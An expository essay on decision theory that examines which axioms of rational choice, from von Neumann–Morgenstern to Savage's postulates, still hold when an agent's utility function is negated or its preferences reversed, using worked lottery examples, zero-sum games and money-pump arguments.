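# Which axioms of rational choice still hold when a utility function is negated

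## What it means to negate a utility function

In standard decision theory, a utility function assigns a number u(x) to every outcome x, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. Negating the function means multiplying all of these numbers by −1, which reverses the agent's ranking of the outcomes.

The model's axioms of rational choice are requirements that decision theorists propose for any reasonable agent's preferences. One is that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Whether an agent with utility function −u satisfies an axiom whenever an agent with u does depends on the axiom, even though such axioms constrain how preferences relate to one another and leave their content open. It also depends on what "turning an agent's values upside down" means, because at least four operations fit that description.

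### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

The theory starts with preferences and derives utility from them. A preference relation, written ≽, is a ranking in which x ≽ y means the agent likes x at least as much as y. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ∼ y. The ranking covers lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a coin toss that leads to one outcome on heads and another on tails. A lottery's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

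Without lotteries, utility numbers would mean very little. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. With lotteries, we can arbitrarily set the utility of one reward at 0 and of a better one at 1, then find the lottery between them that the agent likes exactly as much as a third reward ranked between the two. If that lottery gives a one-in-five chance of the better reward, the third reward has utility 1/5.

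John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences allow this procedure to succeed. Write λp + (1 − λ)r for the lottery that yields p with probability λ and r otherwise. Then, for all lotteries p, q and r, the conditions are:

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both).
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: if p ≻ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
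- Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse than q.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q. The number of axioms varies by source. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, has three because he combines completeness and transitivity into a single ordering axiom. The textbook has five. Its extra axiom is that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they lead to the same rewards with the same probabilities, even if some of their prizes are further lotteries. This axiom holds automatically if a lottery is defined as a probability distribution over outcomes.

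The word "utility" misled people from the beginning. Economists had long used it for a measure of psychic satisfaction, and by Fishburn's account it took about a decade to clear up the misunderstandings of von Neumann and Morgenstern's new theory. Several writers wished the two had picked another term. In their theory, u only summarizes preferences among lotteries. An agent with utility function −u ranks those lotteries in the opposite order, but it need not be miserable or spiteful.

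### What a change of sign does to the numbers

Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 4 and 10 to losing €100, breaking even and winning €100. The agent prefers a fair coin toss to win or lose €100 over breaking even for sure, because the toss has an expected utility of 5 and breaking even has a utility of 4. More generally, a gamble that wins €100 with probability p and loses €100 otherwise has an expected utility of 10p, so the agent is indifferent between the gamble and breaking even when p = 0.4.

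Replacing u with 2u + 3 changes the utilities to 3, 11 and 23. The toss then has an expected utility of 13, compared with 11 for breaking even, and solving 3 + 20p = 11 still gives p = 0.4, so the agent's preferences are the same as before. Functions of the form au + b with a > 0 are called positive affine transformations of u. Applying one is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not the temperatures. Fishburn proves that two functions rank all lotteries with finitely many outcomes in the same order by expected value if and only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Squaring the original utilities, for example, gives 0, 16 and 100, which keeps the three outcomes in order, but the agent would then accept the gamble at any chance of winning above 0.16 instead of 0.4.

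Negating a utility function multiplies it by a = −1, which the condition a > 0 rules out. The utilities become 0, −4 and −10. The toss is now worth −5 and breaking even is worth −4, so this agent prefers to break even. Both agents are indifferent at p = 0.4, since −10p = −4 has the same solution as 10p = 4. Above 0.4, only the original agent prefers the gamble, and below 0.4, only the agent with −u does.

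The same holds for every pair of lotteries, because the expected value of −u is minus the expected value of u. So −u represents the reversed preference, which ranks x above y exactly when the original ranks y above x. If a function w also represents the reversed preference, then −w represents the original, so by Fishburn's theorem −w is a positive affine transformation of u. The functions that represent the reversed preference are therefore those of the form −au + b with a > 0.

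One of these is 10 − u, which gives the three outcomes utilities of 10, 6 and 0, none of them negative. Conversely, subtracting 1,000 from u makes every utility negative without changing any preference. Whether an agent's utilities are above or below zero depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, so negation here means reversing the agent's preferences.

### Four operations that are easy to confuse

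The simplest operation is to reverse the whole preference relation, including preferences between lotteries. This does not require a utility function, so it makes sense even for an agent who violates the axioms and has no u to negate.

A negated agent assigns final outcomes the utility −u, keeps the original agent's beliefs and decision rule, and derives all its other preferences from these. If the rule is to maximize expected utility, the calculation above shows that the result is the reversed preference. Some other decision rules lead to a different preference.

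An agent might also keep u and deliberately choose the worst option available. In a single choice it behaves like an agent with the reversed preference relation, but it is acting against its own preferences, which have not changed.

Finally, one can flip the outcomes by using u(−x) in place of −u(x), so that each gain swaps utilities with the loss of the same size. In the example, this gives losing, breaking even and winning the utilities 10, 4 and 0, compared with 10, 6 and 0 for the negated agent on the comparable scale. Both agents reverse the original ranking of the three outcomes. But the agent with flipped outcomes values the toss at 5 and breaking even at 4, so it takes the toss, as the original agent did. It must agree with the original agent here because flipping the outcomes leaves both a fair toss for €100 either way and breaking even unchanged. An agent can thus rank every outcome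 in the opposite order and still agree with the original agent about a gamble.

| Agent | Ranking, best first | Choice between breaking even and the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | winning, toss, breaking even, losing | toss |
| Reversed preference | losing, breaking even, toss, winning | breaking even |
| Negated agent (expected utility) | losing, breaking even, toss, winning | breaking even |
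| Original ranking, worst option chosen | winning, toss, breaking even, losing | breaking even |
| Flipped outcomes | losing, toss, breaking even, winning | toss |

Offered all four options at once, every one of the altered agents picks losing €100, which is probably why people run the operations together.

### The swap test

We can test mechanically whether an axiom survives the reversal of a preference relation by swapping the two sides of every preference sign in the axiom and checking whether the result is equivalent to the original. If it is, the axiom is sign-invariant, meaning that it holds for a preference relation if and only if it holds for the reversed relation. Otherwise, the axiom is one-sided, meaning that some preference relation satisfies it but the reversal of that relation does not.

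The condition that nobody strictly prefers both x to y and y to x trivially survives negation, because reversing each preference only changes the order of the condition's two halves. Any condition that names a favourite fails, because "the agent prefers tea to coffee" becomes "the agent prefers coffee to tea".

A convexity axiom that Fishburn uses is a less obvious case. One of its clauses says that if p is better than both q and r, then p is better than any mixture of q and r. The swap turns this into the clause that if p is worse than both q and r, then p is worse than any mixture of them. An expected-utility maximizer satisfies both clauses, but they are not equivalent. Suppose an agent cares only about predictability and ranks lotteries over money by their variance, smallest first. Mixing two lotteries never produces a variance below the smaller of the two, so this agent satisfies the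 original clause. But it violates the swapped one. It ranks a fair toss between €0 and €2 below both a certain €0 and a certain €100, yet far above a fair toss between €0 and €100, which is a mixture of those two certainties. The swap therefore does not preserve this clause on its own. It does preserve the full axiom, because Fishburn includes both clauses, along with one about indifference that the swap leaves unchanged. The conditions on mixing and continuity in the 1944 axioms also come in pairs, and the swap turns each condition into its partner.

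Before swapping preference signs in the test, one has to write out any that are implied by words such as "best", "improvement" or "at least as good". The probabilities stay where they are, so in λp + (1 − λ)r the λ remains attached to p, because reversing what an agent likes does not change how likely anything is.

The test works because of the duality principle of order theory. Every ordered set has a dual, which has the same elements in the opposite order, and every statement about an order has a dual statement, in which each order sign is reversed. According to the online notes *Ordered Sets*, a statement is true of an order if and only if its dual statement is true of the dual order. The proof on ProofWiki's *Duality Principle (Order Theory)/Local Duality* is essentially that reversing both the signs in a statement and the order it describes gives back the original claim.

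The swap test checks whether an axiom Φ is equivalent to its swapped version Φ*. By the duality principle, Φ holds for the reversed preference exactly when Φ* holds for the original. If Φ and Φ* are equivalent, Φ therefore holds for both relations or for neither. If they are not equivalent, some preference relation satisfies one and violates the other, so Φ holds for only one of that relation and its reversal.

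A theorem on ordered sets may not apply directly to preferences, because mathematicians usually define a partial order so that two different elements never tie, and agents are often indifferent between different things. Priestley (2002), in *Ordered Sets and Complete Lattices*, uses the name pre-order for the looser notion that allows ties. *Lecture 17*, from a course that covers category theory, defines an opposite for every preorder and leaves it as an exercise to show that the opposite is also a preorder and that taking the opposite twice restores the original. The cancelling argument holds for any relation between two things, whether or not it is transitive or complete, so we can use it to examine transitivity and completeness without assuming either.

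The swap test concerns reversed preferences, which are distinct from the negated agent, but a definition in Weng (2012), *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility*, connects the two. Weng considers rules for ranking acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and assumes that preferences among acts result from preferences among consequences. To form the dual of such a preference relation, Weng reverses the order of the consequences, so that the agent prefers bad ones to good ones, ranks the acts by the same rule, and then reverses that ranking. So f is at least as good as g under the dual exactly when an agent that prefers bad consequences finds g at least as good as f.

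Weng's dual therefore reverses both the consequences and the acts, whereas the order theorist's dual makes only one reversal. Weng calls a preference relation autodual when the two reversals cancel and leave the original ranking of acts. Equivalently, the negated agent has the reversed preference. Expected utility is autodual, as the arithmetic with 0, 4 and 10 illustrated. Pessimistic utility, a family of rules that includes judging each act by its worst consequence, is not autodual. Its dual is optimistic utility.

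Weng adds that a rational decision maker would prefer an autodual rule, since any other rule ignores information that its dual could supply. This seems hasty, because being able to refine a ranking by consulting the dual does not mean that one ought to. Someone who looks only at worst cases may well be ignoring the best cases on purpose.

### The opponent in a zero-sum game

Game theory has relied on negated utility functions from the start. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' utilities sum to zero at every outcome, so if one player's utility function is u, the other's is −u.

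Suppose two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. The first player gets utility 0 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 10 if they choose differently. The second player's utility is the negative of the first's. If the first player chooses A with probability 3/8, their expected utility is 6.25 whatever the second player does. It is 5/8 × 10 against A, and 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 4 against B. If the second player also chooses A with probability 3/8, the first player's expected utility is 6.25 whatever the first player does, so the second player's is −6.25. Neither can therefore gain by switching strategies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such a pair of strategies, with a single value, in every two-player zero-sum game where both players have finitely many options.

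The theorem does not depend on which player's utility function is called u and which is called −u. Both players rank lotteries by expected utility and satisfy the four axioms. Game theorists hold them to the same standard of good play and do not infer from the minus sign that the second player is making a mistake.

It does matter that the opponent's utility function really is −u, and a bet for money does not ensure that. Suppose the €100 passes between two people with identical tastes, each with utilities 0, 4 and 10 for losing, breaking even and winning. When the first person loses, breaks even or wins, the second person's utilities are 10, 4 and 0, which is u(−x), the flipped-outcomes case. The two people's utilities then sum to 10, 8 and 10. Although the bet is zero-sum in euros, both people prefer the coin toss to calling the bet off. An agent with u and an agent with −u never share a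 strict preference, so rescaling the utilities cannot make their sum constant. A true zero-sum opponent would have utilities 10, 6 and 0, or some positive affine transformation of these, and would want to call off exactly those bets that the first person wanted to make.

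## Completeness and transitivity

Completeness and transitivity are both sign-invariant. Negating the utility function swaps p ≽ q for q ≽ p. This turns completeness (p ≽ q or q ≽ p) into q ≽ p or p ≽ q, which is the same condition. It turns transitivity (if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r) into the condition that if q ≽ p and r ≽ q, then r ≽ p. This is the original axiom with the labels p and r exchanged, and it is equivalent because the axiom covers every choice of p, q and r.

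Negation also preserves two conditions weaker than transitivity. Acyclicity rules out circles of strict preference: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then Xₙ is not strictly preferred to X₁. Strong acyclicity, which economists call Suzumura consistency, also rules out circles of weak preference that contain at least one strict preference. A circle read backwards is still a circle, so a preference relation contains one exactly when its reversal does.

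Two models of choice under uncertainty show how an agent can violate completeness or transitivity. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. A ticket has utility 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility lies between 2.5 and 7.5. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares two ways of using such a range. With Bewley preferences, a person weakly prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the range. This person cannot rank the ticket against a sure utility of 4 or of 5, which violates completeness. With justifiable preferences, the option only has to do at least as well at one probability in the range. This person weakly prefers 4 to the ticket, because the ticket's expected utility could be 2.5, and weakly prefers the ticket to 5, because it could be 7.5.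 But they do not weakly prefer 4 to 5, which violates transitivity.

After negation, the ticket is worth between −7.5 and −2.5, and the sure options are worth −4 and −5. The first person still cannot rank the ticket against either sure option. The second person weakly prefers the option worth −5 to the ticket and the ticket to the option worth −4, but does not weakly prefer the option worth −5 to the one worth −4. The second person's preferences over the three options therefore still violate transitivity, but in the opposite order.

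### Negating a set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, because any two numbers are comparable, but a set of functions can. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), a set of functions represents a preference relation if x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set. If two functions in the set rank a pair of options in opposite ways, the agent does not rank the pair, or "reserves a judgment", as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) puts it. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) relies on a theorem of Evren and Ok that every continuous and transitive preference relation has such a set, whether or not it is complete.

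To reverse the preference, we have to negate every function in the set. Suppose u₁ gives three job offers A, A− and B the values 3, 2 and 1, while u₂ gives them 1, 0 and 3. The agent prefers A to A− and does not rank either against B. If we negate both functions, the agent prefers A− to A and still does not rank either against B. If we negate only u₁, the agent instead prefers B to both of the others and does not rank A against A−.

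If the agent's set of utility functions consists of u and −u, negating both gives the same set, so reversing the agent's preferences leaves them unchanged. This agent is indifferent between options with the same u and cannot rank any others. If an agent's preferences are complete, reversing them leaves them unchanged only if the agent is indifferent between all options.

### A money pump and its mirror image

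The swap test shows that neither axiom favours a sign. But an argument for an axiom might still depend on premises that do.

The best-known argument for acyclicity is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). The person cannot taste a difference of one lump, and so prefers the cup with less sugar when choosing between A and B or between B and C. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer C to A, which gives the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

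Suppose the person has A. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A and then B in exchange for C, and the person accepts both trades. The exploiter then offers A back in exchange for B and a small sum of money. Accepting would leave the person with A−, which is A with that much less money. If A− ≻ B, the person accepts and has paid to get back the option they started with. Gustafsson calls A− a souring of A, meaning that it is certainly worse than A in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening is certainly better in one such respect. Money has no special role here. Gustafsson points out that freely losing money is not irrational if you do not prefer to have more of it.

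A person who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the trap. They can see that they would choose A− over B at the end, so accepting B means ending up with A−. If they prefer C to A−, which is plausible if they prefer C to A, they will stop at C and pay nothing.

Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz got around this by having the exploiter ask for the payment first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the person has A and knows that the exploiter will offer A−, then B, then C, each in exchange for A, stopping once they accept an offer. At the third offer, the person would take C, since C ≻ A. At the second, they would take B, since refusing would lead to C and B ≻ C. At the first, they therefore pay and take A−, since refusing would lead to B and A− ≻ B. They could have kept A by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't protect them, because it leads them to accept the first offer. Since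 the trading ends there, the argument also doesn't have to assume that people trust themselves to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

The reversed preference is A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. The same money pump works against it if we exchange B and C and also change the payment. If the original agent wants more money, the agent with reversed preferences wants less, so A with an extra euro, written A+, is better than A for the first agent and worse than A for the second.

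| | Original preference | Reversed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A |
| Trades in the standard pump | A → C → B → A− | A → B → C → A+ |
| Offers in the Upfront Money Pump | A−, B, C | A+, C, B |
| How the agent pays | gives up a euro | takes a euro |

An exploiter who wants money would lose it by pumping the second agent. This does not affect Gustafsson's main premise, which is that a rational agent never knowingly accepts a loss, by its own standards, to end up with something it could have had without that loss. The premise does not depend on what the exploiter gains. However, Gustafsson rejects some other pumps partly because the exploiter might not profit from them. To carry those judgments over to the reversed preference, we would have to reverse the exploiter's preferences too.

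### Agents with nothing left to lose

Both pumps assume that the agent will pay something for what it prefers. To justify this, Gustafsson uses Unidimensional Continuity of Preference: if X ≻ Y, then some souring of X is worse than X but still better than Y. He reasons that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin. He also states what he calls its mirror image, Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference: if X ≻ Y, then some sweetening of Y is better than Y but still worse than X. The first principle provides the A− for pumping the original agent, since A ≻ B. The second provides the A+ for pumping the agent with reversed preferences, since C ≻ A in the original ranking.

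The two principles are not equivalent, although the idea of a margin seems to support both equally. Suppose, in an example that is not Gustafsson's, that an agent gets either tea or coffee, together with m euros, where m is zero or more. Coffee with m euros has utility m, and tea with m euros has utility m + 5. The agent prefers tea with no money to coffee with no money, but no souring of the tea lies between them, because there is no money to take away and replacing the tea with coffee gives the other option itself. So Continuity of Preference fails. Continuity of Dispreference holds for every pair of options, because we can always add a little money to the worse one, such as half the difference in utility, and keep it below the better one.

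Negating u swaps which of the two principles holds and which fails. The new agent dislikes money, so we can always make its preferred option slightly worse by adding money, but we can't improve the other option by removing money if it is already at zero. Each principle, as defined so far, is one-sided, so which one fails for the original agent depends on which end of the scale has a limit. If money had a maximum but no minimum, the original agent would satisfy Continuity of Preference and violate its mirror image.

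The tea drinker maximizes expected utility, so it would be odd to call its preferences irrational. Gustafsson considers a related worry about agents who care only about indivisible things, such as the smallest coin. For them he suggests a weaker principle, under which the agent need only accept some chance of ending up with a souring. The weaker principle also works for the tea drinker if coffee counts as a souring of tea, because a coin toss between tea and coffee is better than coffee for sure. It does not help with an option that has no sourings.

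The money-pump argument can apply even to an agent that likes money and has none to pay with. Gustafsson assumes that a combination of preferences is irrational in all situations if it would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. If the penniless agent's preferences would still form a cycle with an extra euro added to every option, there is a possible situation where it has a euro to lose and the pump works. The only exceptions are cycles that exist solely where the agent has nothing to lose. An agent with the reversed preference pays by taking another euro, so its only exceptions are cycles that exist solely at an upper limit on money.

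### What counts as the same outcome

Another way to resist the argument is to describe the outcomes more finely. The person with the coffee might say that A− is better than B in general, but worse when they could have kept A for free. They would then refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. But if we can always draw such distinctions, no sequence of choices will count against anyone's preferences.

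Gustafsson answers by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He discusses an example from John Broome in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The person feels cowardly only when they stay at home instead of going mountaineering. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so staying at home instead of mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, and the apparent cycle disappears. But Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped. Once A is no longer available, losing it is a sunk cost, so he does not count "A− when A was free" as a separate outcome.

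An agent satisfies a requirement that mentions only indifference exactly when its reversal does, because negating the utility function leaves x ∼ y unchanged. This holds whichever indifferences rationality requires, which people may disagree about. A requirement to prefer not being money-pumped would be different, since the reversal of an agent that satisfied it would violate it.

Broome himself proposes distinguishing two outcomes if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. This rule also favours neither a utility function nor its negation, provided that a preference in either direction counts. Gustafsson objects that the rule would treat two outcomes as identical if they were so different that rationality forbade ranking them at all.

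### From cycles to transitivity

Someone can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker, who cares only about taste, is indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar and between two and three, but prefers three to one. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) notes that the classic pump does not cover cases like this.

The forum post *Money pumping* covers cases of intransitive indifference by assuming that people accept trades they are indifferent about. An exploiter could then swap a person's three lumps for two, swap the two for one, and charge for the trade back to three, which the person prefers to one. The same trades in reverse would exploit someone with the reversed preference. But indifference doesn't require a person to accept the first two trades, and they have a good reason to refuse if they can foresee the third.

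Gustafsson has two better methods, both of which turn the preferences into a strict cycle before using the Upfront Money Pump. The first breaks ties by assuming that if X ∼ Y, then X is better than a souring of Y. The mirror image of this assumption is that a sweetening of Y is better than X. Again, the two assumptions are not equivalent, because losses might break an agent's ties when small gains do not.

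The second method avoids this problem by using gambles. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, each with some positive probability, and consider three gambles on which coffee the person gets:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G₂ | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G₃ | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

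G₁ gives a better coffee than G₂ in event 1, and the person is indifferent between their results in the other two events. Gustafsson assumes that a gamble is better if its result is at least as good in every event and better in at least one event with positive probability. So G₁ ≻ G₂ and, by the same reasoning, G₂ ≻ G₃ and G₃ ≻ G₁. If the person's preferences between coffees were reversed, this assumption would still apply, because "better" means better by the person's own ranking. All three preferences between gambles would then be reversed, and they would still form a cycle.

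### Whether rationality requires completeness

Neither method covers an agent that has A ≽ B ≽ C but no ranking of A against C. Gustafsson needs a separate argument for completeness to rule this out, and many decision theorists doubt that rationality requires completeness. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness, found the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) also lists Leonard Savage, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler as critics.

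Someone can choose between two options without preferring either or being indifferent between them. This undermines a common defence of completeness, that people always choose something in the end. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

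We could remove the gap by definition, but the resulting relation would not be transitive. Savage worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which is automatically complete, since nobody prefers each of two things to the other. In our example, the egg with a dollar is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the egg alone, yet the egg with a dollar is preferred to the egg alone.

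The simplest money pump against incomplete preferences starts with an agent that has A and cannot rank B against either A or A−. The agent might trade A for B and then B for A−, but it might also keep B, so its preferences do not force it to lose anything. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is designed to force a loss. It assumes an agent that has A and cannot rank A against B or B−, nor B against A− or A−−, where A−− is worse than A− and B− is a worse version of B. The exploiter will offer A−, then A−−, then B, then B−, each in exchange for A, until the agent accepts.

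If the agent turns down B, it might end up with A or B−. B− is worse than B, and A is not better than B, so Gustafsson argues that the agent should take B as a precaution. When offered A−−, it is effectively choosing between A−− and B, and it might choose either. So turning down A− at the start could lead to A−− but not to anything better than A−. The agent therefore accepts A− as the same kind of precaution, which means it pays for A.

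*There are no coherence theorems* proposes blocking this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After refusing A−, an agent with this policy will not take A−−, and after refusing B it will not take B−. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer, knowing it will end up with A or B. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices, the policy never requires it to choose against a preference. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley similarly argues that agents with incomplete preferences can still be rational over a sequence of choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives formal conditions under which such agents never accept sure losses or forgo sure gains.

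Gustafsson would reply that the policy depends on irrelevant history. When the agent is choosing between A and B−, the fact that it could have had B is a sunk cost, and he sees nothing irrational about taking B−. He may well be right, but that does not show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. The essay is about whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, and for that question it is enough that they could avoid losses by following the policy. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and his argument needs the stronger assumption that the rationality of a choice never depends on options that are no longer available.

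Neither side's case depends on the sign of the agent's utilities. If an agent does not rank two options, an agent with the reverse preferences does not rank them either. The proposed policy uses the agent's own ranking, whatever that is. Gustafsson's precaution rules out continuing only when continuing could lead to something worse than stopping and could not lead to anything better. If the preferences are reversed and the possible results stay the same, continuing could lead to something better and not to anything worse, so the same principle rules out stopping.

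The pump needs sourings that preserve the gap, and a pump for the reversed preference needs sweetenings of the original options that preserve it. Gustafsson takes gaps to be insensitive to some sourings and some sweetenings, so the difference matters only for options that cannot get any worse or cannot get any better. He discusses the extreme case of never existing, which does not seem to have any sourings, and responds by excluding outcomes that could not result from any decision the agent might face.

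In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) denies that rationality requires completeness or transitivity and argues that strong acyclicity is enough. Gustafsson also defends strong acyclicity, and he can do so even if his argument for completeness fails, because his money pump for strong acyclicity does not assume completeness.

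## Independence and the sure-thing principle

Independence concerns what happens when we dilute two lotteries with the same third one. The version in the 1944 axioms covers only strict preference. A fuller version says that for all lotteries A, B and C, and every λ strictly between 0 and 1:

A ≽ B if and only if λA + (1 − λ)C ≽ λB + (1 − λ)C.

Negating the utility function reverses every preference, so the independence axiom becomes the condition that B ≽ A if and only if λB + (1 − λ)C ≽ λA + (1 − λ)C. This is the original axiom with A and B exchanged. Since the axiom covers every pair of lotteries, independence still holds after negation.

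The earlier agent, with utilities of 0, 4 and 10, values the fair toss for €100 at 5 and breaking even at 4. Suppose a referee first flips another coin. On heads, the agent gets the option it chose, and on tails, it wins €100 regardless. Choosing the toss is then worth 7.5 and choosing to break even is worth 7. If tails means losing €100 instead, the values are 2.5 and 2. The toss is worth half a unit more in both cases because C contributes the same amount to both mixtures and the difference between A and B is multiplied by λ. For the agent with −u, the values are −7.5 and −7 in the first case and −2.5 and −2 in the second, so breaking even is worth half a unit more in both.

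### The Allais choices in reverse

Fishburn gives the economist Maurice Allais, who wrote on the subject in the early 1950s, much of the credit for the growing awareness that people's considered judgments often violate expected utility theory, and do so in predictable ways. In the best-known example, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets and receives a prize that depends on the option they chose beforehand:

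| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| 2 | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| 3 | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2 but option 4 to option 3, which violates independence. Let A be €1 million for sure, and let B be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of €5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Option 1 gives an 11% chance of A, option 2 gives an 11% chance of B, and both give €1 million the other 89% of the time. Options 3 and 4 give the same chances of A and B, respectively, but nothing the other 89% of the time. So anyone who satisfies independence prefers option 1 to option 2 if and only if they prefer option 3 to option 4.

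Preferring option 1 to option 2 requires that 11u(€1 million) > 10u(€5 million) + u(nothing). Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires the opposite inequality. Reversing both preferences reverses both inequalities, but they still contradict each other, so no utility function fits either the original or the reversed preferences.

The reversed preferences are not especially strange for an agent that would rather not have money. When it would otherwise get €1 million for certain, it accepts a 10% risk of getting €5 million in exchange for a 1% chance of getting nothing. But when it already has an 89% chance of getting nothing, it won't take the same risk to raise that chance to 90%.

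People often defend the usual Allais choices by saying that certainty has a value of its own. This does not justify the choices of an agent with reversed preferences, who turns down the certain option. To defend those, one would have to say instead that hope has a value of its own, or that certainty makes a bad outcome worse. So a justification for violating independence can depend on the direction of the preferences, even though the axiom does not. Anyone who weakens independence to allow such choices must also specify what an agent with a negated utility function would choose, because negating the function may no longer reverse the preference.

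### Savage's seven postulates

In these examples the probabilities are given as part of the lotteries. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derives probabilities from preferences among acts, which assign consequences to states of the world. An event is a set of states. If an agent would rather win a prize when one event occurs than when another does, Savage concludes that the agent considers the first event more probable. Reversing an agent's preferences might therefore also change the beliefs we derive from them.

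Savage proposes seven postulates, P1 to P7, and mainly wants to use them to "police [his] own decisions for consistency". P1 says that the agent's preference relation is complete and transitive. The sure-thing principle is the informal idea behind several of the others. Savage illustrates it with a businessman who is thinking of buying property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. If his preferences were reversed, he would decline in either case, and by the same principle he would decline without knowing the winner.

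Savage did not make the sure-thing principle a postulate, because he would then have needed further postulates about knowledge and possibility. Decision theorists now usually use the name for P2 alone, but *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) points out that Savage also used the principle to motivate P3 and P7.

They write fEg for the act that has the same results as f if the event E occurs and the same results as g if it does not. A consequence x can take the place of f or g, so xEy means getting x if E occurs and y otherwise. The agent prefers f to g "given E" if it prefers f to g after we change the two acts so that they agree outside E. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only when it occurs, which amounts to treating the event as practically impossible. With this notation, all seven postulates turn out to be sign-invariant:

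| Postulate | Requirement | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | ≽ is complete and transitive. | P1 with the acts relabelled |
| P2 | fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′. | P2 with f and g exchanged |
| P3 | If E is not null, then x ≽ y if and only if xEh ≽ yEh. | P3 with x and y exchanged |
| P4 | If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if zAw ≽ zBw. | P4 with each event replaced by its complement |
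| P5 | There are consequences x and y with x ≻ y. | P5 with x and y exchanged |
| P6 | If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x we can divide the states into finitely many events such that f ≻ g still holds if either act yields x throughout any one event. | P6 with its clauses about changing f and changing g exchanged |
| P7 | If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds with ≼ in place of ≽. | P7 with its two halves exchanged |

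Under P2, if two acts have the same results outside an event, those shared results should not affect how the agent ranks them. The Allais choices violate P2 because options 1 and 2 give the same prize on tickets 12–100, as do options 3 and 4, and the two pairs differ only in that shared prize. In Savage's theory, independence is a theorem. The proof replaces the chance λ with an event of probability λ and compares acts that have the same results outside that event.

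P3 requires the agent to rank consequences the same way whatever event occurs. In Savage's example, someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was not going to be near water. Savage argues that this doesn't violate P3, because the relevant consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a suit. P3 survives negation because the ranking of consequences is reversed in every event. Negating the utility function in only some states would generally break it. P3 makes an exception for null events, but these are defined using only indifference, so they are the same for the agent and its reversal.

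P5 rules out an agent that is indifferent between all consequences, and with it the case in which reversal changes nothing.

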